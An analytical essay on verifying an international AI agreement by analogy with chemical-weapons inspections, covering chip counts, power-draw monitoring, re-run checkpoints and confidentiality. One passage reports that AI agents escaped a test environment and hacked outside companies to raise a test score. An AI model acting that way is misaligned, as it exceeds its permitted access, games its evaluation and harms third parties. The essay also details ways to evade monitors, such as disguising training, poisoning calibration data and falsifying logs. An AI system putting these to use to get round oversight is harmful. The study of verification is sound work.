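If inspectors chose plants at random and used their full allowance, a government that hid weapons work in one of its 400 declared plants would run a 5 per cent risk each year of a visit to that plant. Over ten years the risk would reach 40 per cent. At the actual worldwide inspection rate of about 3 per cent a year, the ten-year risk would be 26 per cent. The government would also have five days' warning to clean up. This is a weak deterrent to a programme that needs years of production.

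The Secretariat also compares import and export figures, but these often disagree. Members declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting thresholds for 2023, and 567 of them (70 per cent) showed discrepancies. Many of these may arise because companies and customs officers record shipments differently. So many harmless discrepancies would make it hard to spot one that reflects a violation, and efforts to track AI chips by comparing sales records with inventories would probably face the same problem.

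### How industry came to accept inspectors

In the 1980s, chemical companies had reason to worry about being associated with chemical weapons. Iraq was using mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran, and Western firms had supplied some of the ingredients and equipment. In early 1989 the press reported that the West German company Imhausen had helped Libya build a weapons plant at Rabta. The same year, the American company Alcolac pleaded guilty to illegally exporting thiodiglycol. The industry was also still dealing with the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people.

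A treaty was also becoming likely, with or without industry's help. In 1984 the American vice-president, George Bush, presented a draft treaty in Geneva with very intrusive inspections. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the main American trade group, decided it would do better to influence the rules than to fight them. Will Carpenter, an executive at Monsanto, led much of this work. European, Japanese, Canadian and Australian trade groups also took part. Their experts met the negotiators in Geneva to explain how chemical plants operate and what kinds of information competitors could exploit.

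In September 1989 the Australian government hosted a conference in Canberra for officials from more than 60 countries and representatives of the chemical industry. The industry representatives publicly declared their opposition to chemical weapons and offered to help governments complete the ban. This made it harder for any one firm to resist later and gave diplomats a partner with practical knowledge of the sites they wanted to inspect.

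Governments meanwhile tested the procedures in national trial inspections, in which a state's own officials acted as international inspectors at a working plant, usually with the owner's help. The American trial took place in 1989 at an Akzo chemical plant in West Virginia. These trials let managers judge the disruption for themselves and showed negotiators which records companies actually kept.

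The resulting treaty has many features that companies would want, including reporting thresholds, broad bands in place of exact tonnages, limits on the length and number of visits, and facility agreements. Its Confidentiality Annex requires the OPCW to ask only for the information it needs and to show it only to staff who need it. Inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that still lets them do their job. All staff sign a secrecy agreement that lasts for five years after they leave. The Director-General must discipline anyone who leaks, and can waive their immunity from prosecution in serious cases. A commission handles disputes between states over breaches.

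The Annex states that the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a firm that lost a valuable process would have to seek a remedy from an individual inspector or through its own government. Chemical companies accepted this, perhaps because a team that visits for a day or two is unlikely to learn enough to copy a process. An AI developer might not accept it, since one stolen file could contain its entire product.

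### The ratification fight and a late start

The Convention also restricts trade with countries that stay out. Members may not transfer Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members. A ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them followed in April 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. Members may export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members only if the importing country certifies the end use. In the OPCW's latest figures, seven members declared exports of four Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-members.

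Supporters of the treaty cited these rules in the American debate over ratification. By early 1997 the treaty was about to take effect, but the Senate had not approved it. The CMA warned that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in export sales if the United States stayed out. Opponents replied that inspectors would steal trade secrets and that thousands of smaller firms would face new paperwork.

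Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary who had also run a drug company, told senators that large companies get along well with big government, and that their ability to handle bureaucracy was a barrier to smaller competitors. The Senate still approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect.

Inspectors did not visit American plants until three years after approval. Members had to submit their first declarations within 30 days of the treaty taking effect, but Congress did not pass the law requiring American companies to report until October 1998, and the Commerce Department completed its regulations at the end of 1999. The United States submitted its industrial declaration in the spring of 2000, and the first inspections of its commercial plants followed in May. Until then, inspectors were visiting companies in Europe and Japan but not their American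 competitors.

Other states besides the United States were also late, and Trapp judges that the OPCW handled such failings well. The Secretariat clarified problems informally and sent experts to help, and the Executive Council set targets for states that had fallen behind. This patience suited governments that were willing but disorganised. It would work poorly with a government that was delaying on purpose, which can look the same in the first months.

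### Why drug companies refused something similar

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits. The chairman of the talks, Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text in the spring of 2001. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would put defence programmes and commercial secrets at risk without exposing cheats, and the talks collapsed.

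The American drug industry had opposed routine visits throughout the negotiations. Its trade association, PhRMA, argued that inspectors should come only in response to a specific suspicion, and then under strict safeguards. Its members feared losing trade secrets. A company may spend years developing a microbial strain to make a drug, and a visitor could in principle take a living sample on a swab and grow more of it. A sample of a bulk chemical reveals much less, because the commercial value usually lies in knowing how to make it cheaply at scale.

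The visits that PhRMA opposed would have been fairly mild. Under the 2001 text, the host would have largely decided what visitors could see on a randomly chosen visit. Chemical companies had accepted inspectors with more power than that, so a light burden cannot have been enough by itself to persuade an industry.

Drug companies also had less to gain. The public did not associate them with biological weapons as it associated chemical companies with poison gas, and the protocol carried no trade restrictions comparable to the Convention's. The American government's position also differed, which makes the comparison less clean. It had led the chemical negotiations, and Thakur and Haru consider that leadership crucial. Much of the government was sceptical of the biological protocol, so industry's opposition may only have reinforced a decision that officials were inclined to make anyway.

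### Which reasons mattered most

The CMA's $600 million figure was a powerful argument in the Senate, but it cannot explain how the industry's support began. Companies had declared their support at Canberra more than three years before governments signed the treaty, and the sum was only about 1 per cent of American chemical exports, then worth some $60 billion a year. Market access probably explains why companies lobbied so hard in 1997, when the penalties were close, but not why they first accepted inspection.

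Concern for reputation better explains the industry's support in the 1980s. Hardly any chemical company earned much of its income from weapons, so supporting a ban cost the industry very little in sales. Opposing one would have made it look as if it had something to hide.

Chemical companies' early say in the rules turned general goodwill into terms that plant managers could accept. It also shaped the inspection burden. If companies had stayed out of the negotiations until 1992, they might have faced more frequent visits with fewer protections. But industry's acceptance also depended on the government's backing and on having secrets that a short visit does not expose. The drug industry also had plenty of contact with negotiators and remained opposed.

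The light burden that made inspections easy for companies to tolerate also made the treaty less effective, because an inspection that happens once in 32 years and almost never involves a sample is not very likely to catch anyone.

### What AI companies have offered

Several AI developers asked for outside scrutiny in 2026, though in a different form from the OPCW's. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use external evaluators and disclose the results. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

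The following month, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt.

A week after the disclosure, employees of several companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. SiliconANGLE reported that the signatories said these tools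 did not yet exist.

Support varied by company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an early count in which signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of the combined staff of Google's AI groups. The percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was absent.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that every leading developer admit embedded evaluators, teams from outside organisations with ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei gave METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as an example, and compared the arrangement with the supervisors whom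 regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.

Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord relies on the signatories to monitor themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summarizes the bargain as one in which companies should press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

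By November, Amodei wanted legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases it on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems improving AI systems, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also suggested giving governments the power to block training runs or releases.

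On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits that would require developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. VandeHei and Allen noted that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay.

Embedded evaluators would see far more than the OPCW's inspectors do. They might stay for months, while OPCW teams usually leave an ordinary chemical plant after a day. However, a company can more easily trust a private organisation from its own country, whose staff it knows, than an international official who may be a citizen of a rival power. A right to object to individual inspectors, like the one in the Convention, would help an AI developer a little. But if the United States used it to exclude every Chinese inspector, China would have less reason to believe the results.

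### Whether the chemical industry's reasons apply to AI

AI companies care about their reputations, and Amodei describes how this spreads good practice. When Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by one of its safety policies, he asks the person to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then tend to become more interested in the policy. This may well work for a practice that one company can adopt alone, but it is less clear that it would produce support for a treaty, which requires governments to act.

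AI companies would also have to give up more for a good reputation than chemical companies did. A chemical company could renounce nerve gas and go on selling solvents, but an AI treaty would cover the companies' main product. The reference rule would not limit that product, but the stricter rules that some AI companies now favour might force them to delay their most valuable releases.

Developers are having an early say, which helps negotiators but worries critics just as much. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the commercial race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, made a sharper accusation in November, calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning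 that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs, but that these costs make no sense for the many small custom models businesses use.

Rumsfeld made a similar argument about chemical companies in 1997. The Convention addressed it by exempting small producers through its thresholds, and a compute threshold could do the same for small AI developers. A startup that adapts an existing model for a law firm uses far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The objection is stronger against a rule based on a cluster's capacity, which might require declarations from a firm with only 140 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Negotiators could address Sacks's point by asking such firms for a one-page form and inspecting only the largest sites. They could not exempt small models from every rule because, as VandeHei and Allen observe, safety advocates also worry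 about models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

The burden of inspection would be much heavier for AI than for chemicals. If inspectors visited 3 per cent of AI sites a year at random, the chance of a visit during a particular 90-day training run would be about 0.7 per cent. Since a run can finish in weeks, inspectors would need to monitor every large one, continuously or at frequent intervals.

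The destruction of weapons stockpiles, which the OPCW watched constantly, is a better chemical precedent for inspecting frontier AI training than routine plant inspection. Only a few companies would have to accept such monitoring, and they could easily afford it. Their main concern would be the exposure of secrets. In this respect, AI developers resemble drug companies more than solvent makers, because copied model weights are as useful to a thief as a stolen microbial strain. Developers have good reason to refuse inspectors, as PhRMA's members did, unless the inspectors can work without being able to copy the weights.

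Market access does not yet give AI developers a reason to accept inspection, but governments could change that. The obvious penalty for staying out of an AI treaty would be a ban on buying advanced chips, modelled on the ban on trade in Schedule 2 chemicals. This would persuade China only if joining gave it access to chips it cannot buy now. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", which would rule out the most attractive reward. American developers can already buy the chips, so they would need a different incentive. The European Union could provide one by making inspection a condition of selling models there.

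AI companies want someone to check on their rivals, a motive for accepting inspection that chemical companies lacked. In July, Axios described the labs as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each may prefer a slower race but fears losing ground if it slows down alone. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and he argues that only a legal mandate would make every company comply.

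This motive lasts only if rivals face inspection at about the same time. European and Japanese chemical companies tolerated a three-year wait for inspections of their American competitors to begin because the visits were only a small burden. At the pace of the past decade, the compute used for frontier training would grow about 64-fold in three years. No developer could risk slowing down for that long while a competitor's government was still drafting its regulations.

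## Routine inspection of a declared training cluster

Under the reference rule, a state would declare a large training run before it began, naming the cluster, the number of chips, the dates and the expected training compute. Inspectors would have to confirm that the run took place as described and that the same chips did not also carry out an undeclared run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat these as separate problems, because a truthful record of one run does not show what the chips did the rest of the time. They think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks, using security features inside the chips, devices attached to them, and the people who work with them. They expect the technical layers to remain possible to circumvent until research has made substantial progress.

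The table lists the steps in the order inspectors might take them.

| Step | What it would prove | Access needed | State of the method in late 2026 | Chemical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count and identify chips | The declared chips are present, without extra ones | Entry to the halls and a list of serial numbers | Usable now | Tour of the plant's equipment |
| Install cameras and seals | Chips and cables stay in place between visits | Permanent equipment on site | Usable now | Constant watch over weapons destruction |
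| Limit links between groups of chips | A cluster declared for serving customers cannot do a large run | Control of network equipment, but not of code | Needs minor changes to existing technology | 100-litre limit on reaction vessels |
| Measure power | Roughly how much work the chips did, or of what kind | A meter on the supply or a probe on each chip | Tests on single chips and simulations | Balance of raw materials and products |
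| Record traffic in and out | Which data entered and left the site | Taps on every outside link | A design without a working device | Shipping records |
| Re-run parts of the training | The declared computation gives the declared result | Code, data and saved weights, inside a secure facility | Needs a facility that both sides trust | Sampling and analysis |
| Interview staff | Whether their accounts agree with the declaration | Private meetings with employees | Usable now | Interviews with plant staff |

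### Counting chips and checking links

The first visit needs no new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors count the chips in each data centre and set up cameras to make sure none leave. They judge that states could begin immediately if they granted inspectors physical access. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plain-language *Summary* of the paper (2026) adds that inspectors could examine chips for tampering and audit the site's security.

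Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. They could pick serial numbers at random from the operator's list and ask to see those chips, then pick racks at random and look for chips that the list omits. If a fraction *p* of the entries is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false entry with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If an operator has declared 100,000 chips but moved 10,000 of them to a secret site, 30 checks would reveal this with a probability of 96 per cent. Detecting the loss of 1,000 chips with similar confidence would take about 300 checks, but so few H100-class chips could not finish an above-threshold run in any useful time.

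A serial number does not prove that a chip is unmodified. In a 2024 survey, Wasil and colleagues expected physical inspection to need some further research but no fundamental breakthrough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it as deployable now but labour-intensive. The 2026 review also covers a stricter standard, under which auditors would take apart a sample of the hardware as well. The researchers who proposed that standard consider it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

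Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was, since no signal travels faster than light. The chip would sign its answers with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location, so for now inspectors would have to visit.

Inspectors would next check how the chips are connected. Chips that train a model together must exchange large volumes of data about how to adjust its weights, whereas a model that answers customers' questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that, when a state declares a cluster for serving customers, the operator divide it into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. A single group of H100-class chips would need about 62 years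 to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and a group of B200s at the faster rate used earlier would need about 11 years. Like the Convention's limit on reaction vessels, this restricts what a permitted facility could make. It would not help at a cluster carrying out a declared training run, which needs fast links throughout.

### Adding up the computation

At a training cluster, inspectors could use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspectors check it, and the operator then shows that too few chip hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. Chemical inspectors check the quantities in a plant's records in much the same way.

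A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 216 million chip-hours in ninety days. If the chips are H100-class, an undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 69 million of them. Inspectors who could account for more than 68 per cent of the chip-hours would know that no undeclared run had reached 10²⁶ FLOP in that period. Over a full year they would have to account for 92 per cent, because an operator could spread the run across the year by diverting a small share of the cluster each day.

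Inspectors would naturally start with the operator's log, but the operator controls the software that writes it. Chips with suitable security features could sign their own records, and leading chips already have some of these features. Baker and colleagues doubt that the features would withstand a hostile state. Chipmakers rarely invite outside experts to attack their products, and they usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. If the features in current chips proved inadequate, replacing 4 million chips, about as many as Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

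A meter on the power supply avoids this problem, because the inspectors can own it and the operator cannot rewrite its readings. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy should limit the total computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how tight that limit is in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and found that the energy per operation varies widely. On Nvidia's A100, an older chip, the operations they measured used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because of differences in the number format. An operator could therefore do the declared work with operations that need less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work.

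Two things restrict the hidden work. The operator must have enough unexplained energy for it, and the chip must have enough free time. Kimpson and colleagues combine them in one formula:

β(*h*) = the smaller of [*h*(*r*₁ − *r*₀)/*c* + *b*] and [(1 − *h*)γ]

Here β is the most hidden work consistent with the meter reading, as a share of the chip's full-speed capacity in the declared number format. The declared work takes up a share *h* of that capacity, and its energy use per operation could be anywhere from *r*₀ to *r*₁. Each hidden operation uses energy *c*. The term *b* allows for uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one.

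If inspectors can confirm the declared number format, then for the A100 *r*₀ is 1.10 picojoules, *r*₁ is 2.19, *c* is 0.51, *b* is about 0.26 and γ is 2. The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42 per cent of capacity. Both limits then equal 1.16, so the meter could miss more work than the chip could do in the whole period at its declared format's top speed. This assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run might have.

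Inspectors could narrow the range by repeating the declared work on their own chips to measure the energy it takes. That would lower the worst case to 0.34, but only if they could also observe how fast the operator's chips were running, and no method for this is ready. With several further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's overheads, the figure falls to 0.059. If that result carried over to 100,000 H100s, about 5 × 10²⁵ operations could go undetected in ninety days and 1.9 × 10²⁶ in a year. Even under the best conditions Kimpson and colleagues considered, inspectors relying on a meter alone could miss an above-threshold run spread over a year.

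### Recognising work by its power signature

Power measurements may be better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing than how much. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and work unrelated to AI with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They also tried disguising training in four ways. The software detected training under three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. For the fourth, it succeeded 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and an extra rule raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

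A meter on the building's main power supply would be much simpler than a probe on every chip. During training, the chips compute together and then exchange results, so a cluster's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. From five minutes of data, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate, and a meter that takes two readings a second would be enough. Only one of eight disguises defeated it. The method missed the strongest version of that disguise in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs within a day. In small training experiments, that disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. However, the power data were simulated,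 and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm.

Under the reference rule, training is legal at a cluster with a declared run, so inspectors there would need to recognise a particular run, which is harder than detecting training in general. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) comes closer to this harder task. Kimpson recorded the supply current of one H200 doing only permitted work (inference and idling) and fitted a model that raised an alarm whenever the current no longer resembled those recordings. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

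The recordings play the same role as the library of known substances with which a chemist compares a sample. Sarin gives the same result in every laboratory, but inspectors must record a chip's signature on the operator's own equipment, where the operator could interfere. In Kimpson's test, adding about 90 seconds of training to half an hour of calibration recordings made the monitor miss the best-hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made and later test the monitor with work that it should flag.

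This weakness is serious for the reference rule. When one type of training made up 7 per cent of the recordings the monitor learned from, the monitor flagged none of a separate run of the same type. At a cluster with a declared training run, the permitted recordings would have to include training, so the method might miss what inspectors were looking for. It seems better suited to clusters a state has declared for customer service.

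A false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would need to combine signals from many chips before investigating. Kimpson stresses that an alarm means only that the work differs from the declaration, perhaps because of an honest mistake. The operator should have a chance to explain, as a chemical plant does when its figures are inconsistent.

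### Re-running part of the training

The most direct way to test a declared run is to repeat some of it. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Baker and colleagues describe a procedure where inspectors choose stretches of the run at random. Trusted chips then rerun each stretch from a checkpoint, using the declared code and data, and compare the result with what the developer reported.

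Inspectors might need to repeat only a few stretches of a training run to check its log. A developer that wanted to hide 10²⁶ FLOP in the log of a declared run three times that size would have to falsify about a third of the log. If the developer had divided a ninety-day run into 10,000 stretches of 13 minutes each, ten stretches chosen at random would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one false one. Repeating ten stretches would take a thousandth of the original computation, which about 100 chips could do in ninety days. The developer would have to keep 20 petabytes of checkpoints for a model with a trillion weights, and several times more if it also saved the other data needed to resume training.

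This calculation assumes that a false stretch always fails the test, which nobody can yet guarantee. Large computations rarely give identical results on different chips, so inspectors would have to accept an approximate match, and a cheating developer could try to exploit that tolerance. Baker and colleagues say that a developer might be able to fake a training record without doing the work, and that inspectors would need further tests to counter this. Inspectors would also have to time the repetition, since an operator could free up chip-hours by overstating how long the declared work took.

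Choosing whose chips to use for the repetition is also difficult. The developer would not want its code and weights on the inspectors' machines, and the inspectors would have no reason to believe a result from the developer's machines. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests that each side supply chips that it trusts, have both sets repeat the work, and compare the results under controlled conditions, so that neither side has to trust the other's hardware. The system is still a proposal, though Cankaya designed it for quick installation in existing data centres.

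### Is there a chemist's sample for computation?

A chemist can identify a nerve agent from a small sample without relying on the plant manager's account, but no current method can identify a computation without relying on the operator's. Inspectors cannot tell from a model's weights how many operations produced them. A power meter measures energy, but the same amount of energy is consistent with a wide range of possible computation. Inspectors can re-run part of the training to confirm or refute an operator's account, but they need that account first.

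AI inspectors would therefore work more like auditors, looking for contradictions between the declaration, the chip count, the power readings and the repeated work. This partly resembles chemical practice, since OPCW teams seldom take samples at industrial plants. The lack of a direct test would matter more in a dispute. The OPCW can send a disputed sample to several laboratories for independent analysis, but settling a dispute over a training run would depend on how much error to allow in several different estimates.

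Inspectors could also interview staff, and could begin immediately. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Many of them would have noticed a second large training run. Employees might lie in interviews, so Baker and colleagues also recommend regular private contact with inspectors and protected ways to report a violation. They caution that a government could confine a secret project to a small, closely watched group, which could shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering. Inspectors could still interview the people who build and maintain the data centre.

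### Why inspectors could stay on site

Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues similarly recommend continuous monitoring as the main method for AI, with visits to investigate anomalies.

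The OPCW could not afford resident inspectors across the chemical industry. Its industry inspections in 2024 averaged less than half an inspector-day per site open to inspection, whereas thirty resident inspectors would provide almost 11,000 inspector-days a year at a single site. At the top of the pay range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for international inspectors, their salaries would total $3.9 million a year, which is far too much to spend on inspecting a plant that makes solvents.

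Resident inspectors would be a minor expense for a frontier training cluster. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, before buildings and electricity. If the treaty covered twenty such clusters, they would have 600 resident inspectors in total, costing about $78 million a year. That is six times as many inspectors as the OPCW has, but their annual cost would be only 0.13 per cent of the price of the chips.

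Sensors could reduce the number of resident inspectors needed. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise accounting might require a sensor for every AI chip, or millions worldwide, but that one per rack would be enough if governments accepted larger errors. The resident inspectors would then maintain the sensors, respond to alarms, and choose which parts of training to repeat. But the sensors would also give foreign inspectors a continuous record of activity in one of a rival country's most valuable industries.

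### The access that reassures one side exposes the other

In early 1963, Soviet and American negotiators disagreed over how many on-site inspections a ban on nuclear tests should allow each year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, and every visit offered a chance to spy. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

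Daley relates the episode to an argument by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Andrew Coe about why arms control is so rare. An inspected state must reveal enough to show that it is complying, but the same access may expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough for one side and tolerable for the other. A training cluster is the kind of site where Coe and Vaynman expect this conflict to be worst, because satellites and other outside methods are insufficient and inspectors must enter a place where permitted and forbidden work happen together.

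Each step of an AI inspection would reveal different information. A count of chips shows how much computing power a state could mobilise. Daley points out that even summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of outages could show how reliable a country's computers are. Power sensors could reveal more than inspectors need to know. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used similar physical signals to recover the structure and weights of AI models. Re-running part of the training is the most sensitive step, because someone has to load the developer's code and weights onto another machine.

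Daley argues that AI makes the conflict harder to settle, because attempts to solve one part of it can worsen another. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the treaty then use that doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear of spying. Better analysis does not necessarily help, because software that can find a violation in limited data can also find secrets in it. A rival could also store the data until it has better software, so each government would have to consider what future systems might infer from records that look harmless today.

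The 1963 negotiations support this account, but the Convention shows that the cycle can stop. Its members accept rare inspections that leave much doubt, partly because most of them do not want chemical weapons and do not expect a single hidden plant to decide a war. Governments that believed a lead in AI might be decisive would tolerate less doubt and have more to lose from an inspector who learned too much.

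### Checks that disclose less

To limit what a chemical analysis reveals, OPCW inspectors can run their instruments in a "blinded" mode that displays only matches with relevant chemicals. Several proposals would apply the same idea to AI.

Inspectors could collect less detailed data. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current 10 million times a second, but their software worked almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256. The method for whole data centres needs just two readings a second. Negotiators could specify the slowest sensor that is adequate, and the host could check each device against the agreed design before installation. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides use identical devices with simple, public designs, and that the host control how much data leaves them.

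A second option is to give inspectors proof of the data without the data itself. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can work out the contents from the hash. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would hash all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would keep the data, and the inspectors would receive only the hashes. If the inspectors later challenged a record, the operator would have to produce data that matched its hash, for examination in a closed facility. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random challenges would detect the falsification with 96 per cent confidence.

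Their design also protects the operator from the inspectors. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator could confirm that the device was releasing only hashes. Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it difficult to send out a model from a hidden training run unnoticed, but it would not prevent the run itself. It would have to cover every outside link continuously, because a two-terabyte model could leave through a single link of the usual capacity, 100 gigabits a second, in less than three minutes. Guards would also have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a drive.

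A third option is to have a computer examine the secret data and release only the answer. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the non-profit organisation OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a program together, then ran it on private data from more than one of them without any party seeing another's data. Harack argues that software has an advantage over human inspectors because both sides can check exactly what it will retain, while a person cannot be made to forget. The demonstration relied on confidential computing, a feature that isolates a program and its data inside a chip. Harack considers this probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined attempt by the United States or China to break in.

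For the most sensitive work, Harack proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side could supply and guard the chips, so that it could trust the results. The inspected side would control the building and its communications, and search people as they left. It could also limit each result to "pass" or "fail". This would be slow and expensive, but a facility for repeating ten short stretches of a run would be small.

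Cryptographers hope that zero-knowledge proofs will eventually make the shared facility unnecessary. Such a proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In Cankaya's working paper, the first plan is to repeat the work on each side's own chips, and zero-knowledge proofs would replace this if they become practical. Even a perfect proof that the declared work took place would not show that the cluster did nothing else, so inspectors would still need the chip count and the power readings.

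All these methods aim for what Daley calls "filterability", which means that the inspected side can verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on a promise to ignore everything irrelevant. He cites recent research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole inspection system could achieve this against a hostile state. No method would stop a rival from combining a "pass" result with satellite images and hiring records.

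Coe and Vaynman's objection is strongest when inspectors need to test code and weights, and that is where these methods weaken it most. They do little to hide a cluster's size and location, but satellites and power companies' records already reveal much of that. Governments could therefore begin with chip counts, cameras and slow power meters, and add repeated training runs once a shared facility is ready. Daley would like governments, laboratories and chipmakers to test such systems together before treaty talks begin, and to measure what each system detects and what it leaks. Seismologists took two decades to do this for nuclear tests.

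### Who would do the work

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year. A senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Fewer private employers compete for chemical inspectors, while any company that had to admit a good AI inspector would probably want to hire that person.

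An AI inspectorate would need frontier engineers for only some posts. Technicians could count chips, check seals and maintain sensors for ordinary international salaries. The experts who designed the tests and judged whether a repeated run matched the original could work from headquarters and serve many sites. Fifty of them at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, still less than the cost of the 600 residents in the earlier example. The more likely obstacle is political, because member states might refuse to pay a specialist several times as much as the head of the organisation.

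The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years of service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that this already drives experienced people away. A limit gives member states regular chances to place their own nationals. It would do less damage in AI than in chemistry, because knowledge of AI training goes out of date quickly. It would be more harmful for resident inspectors, who would need to know a site well enough to notice changes. An AI treaty could exempt them or let them return after a break.

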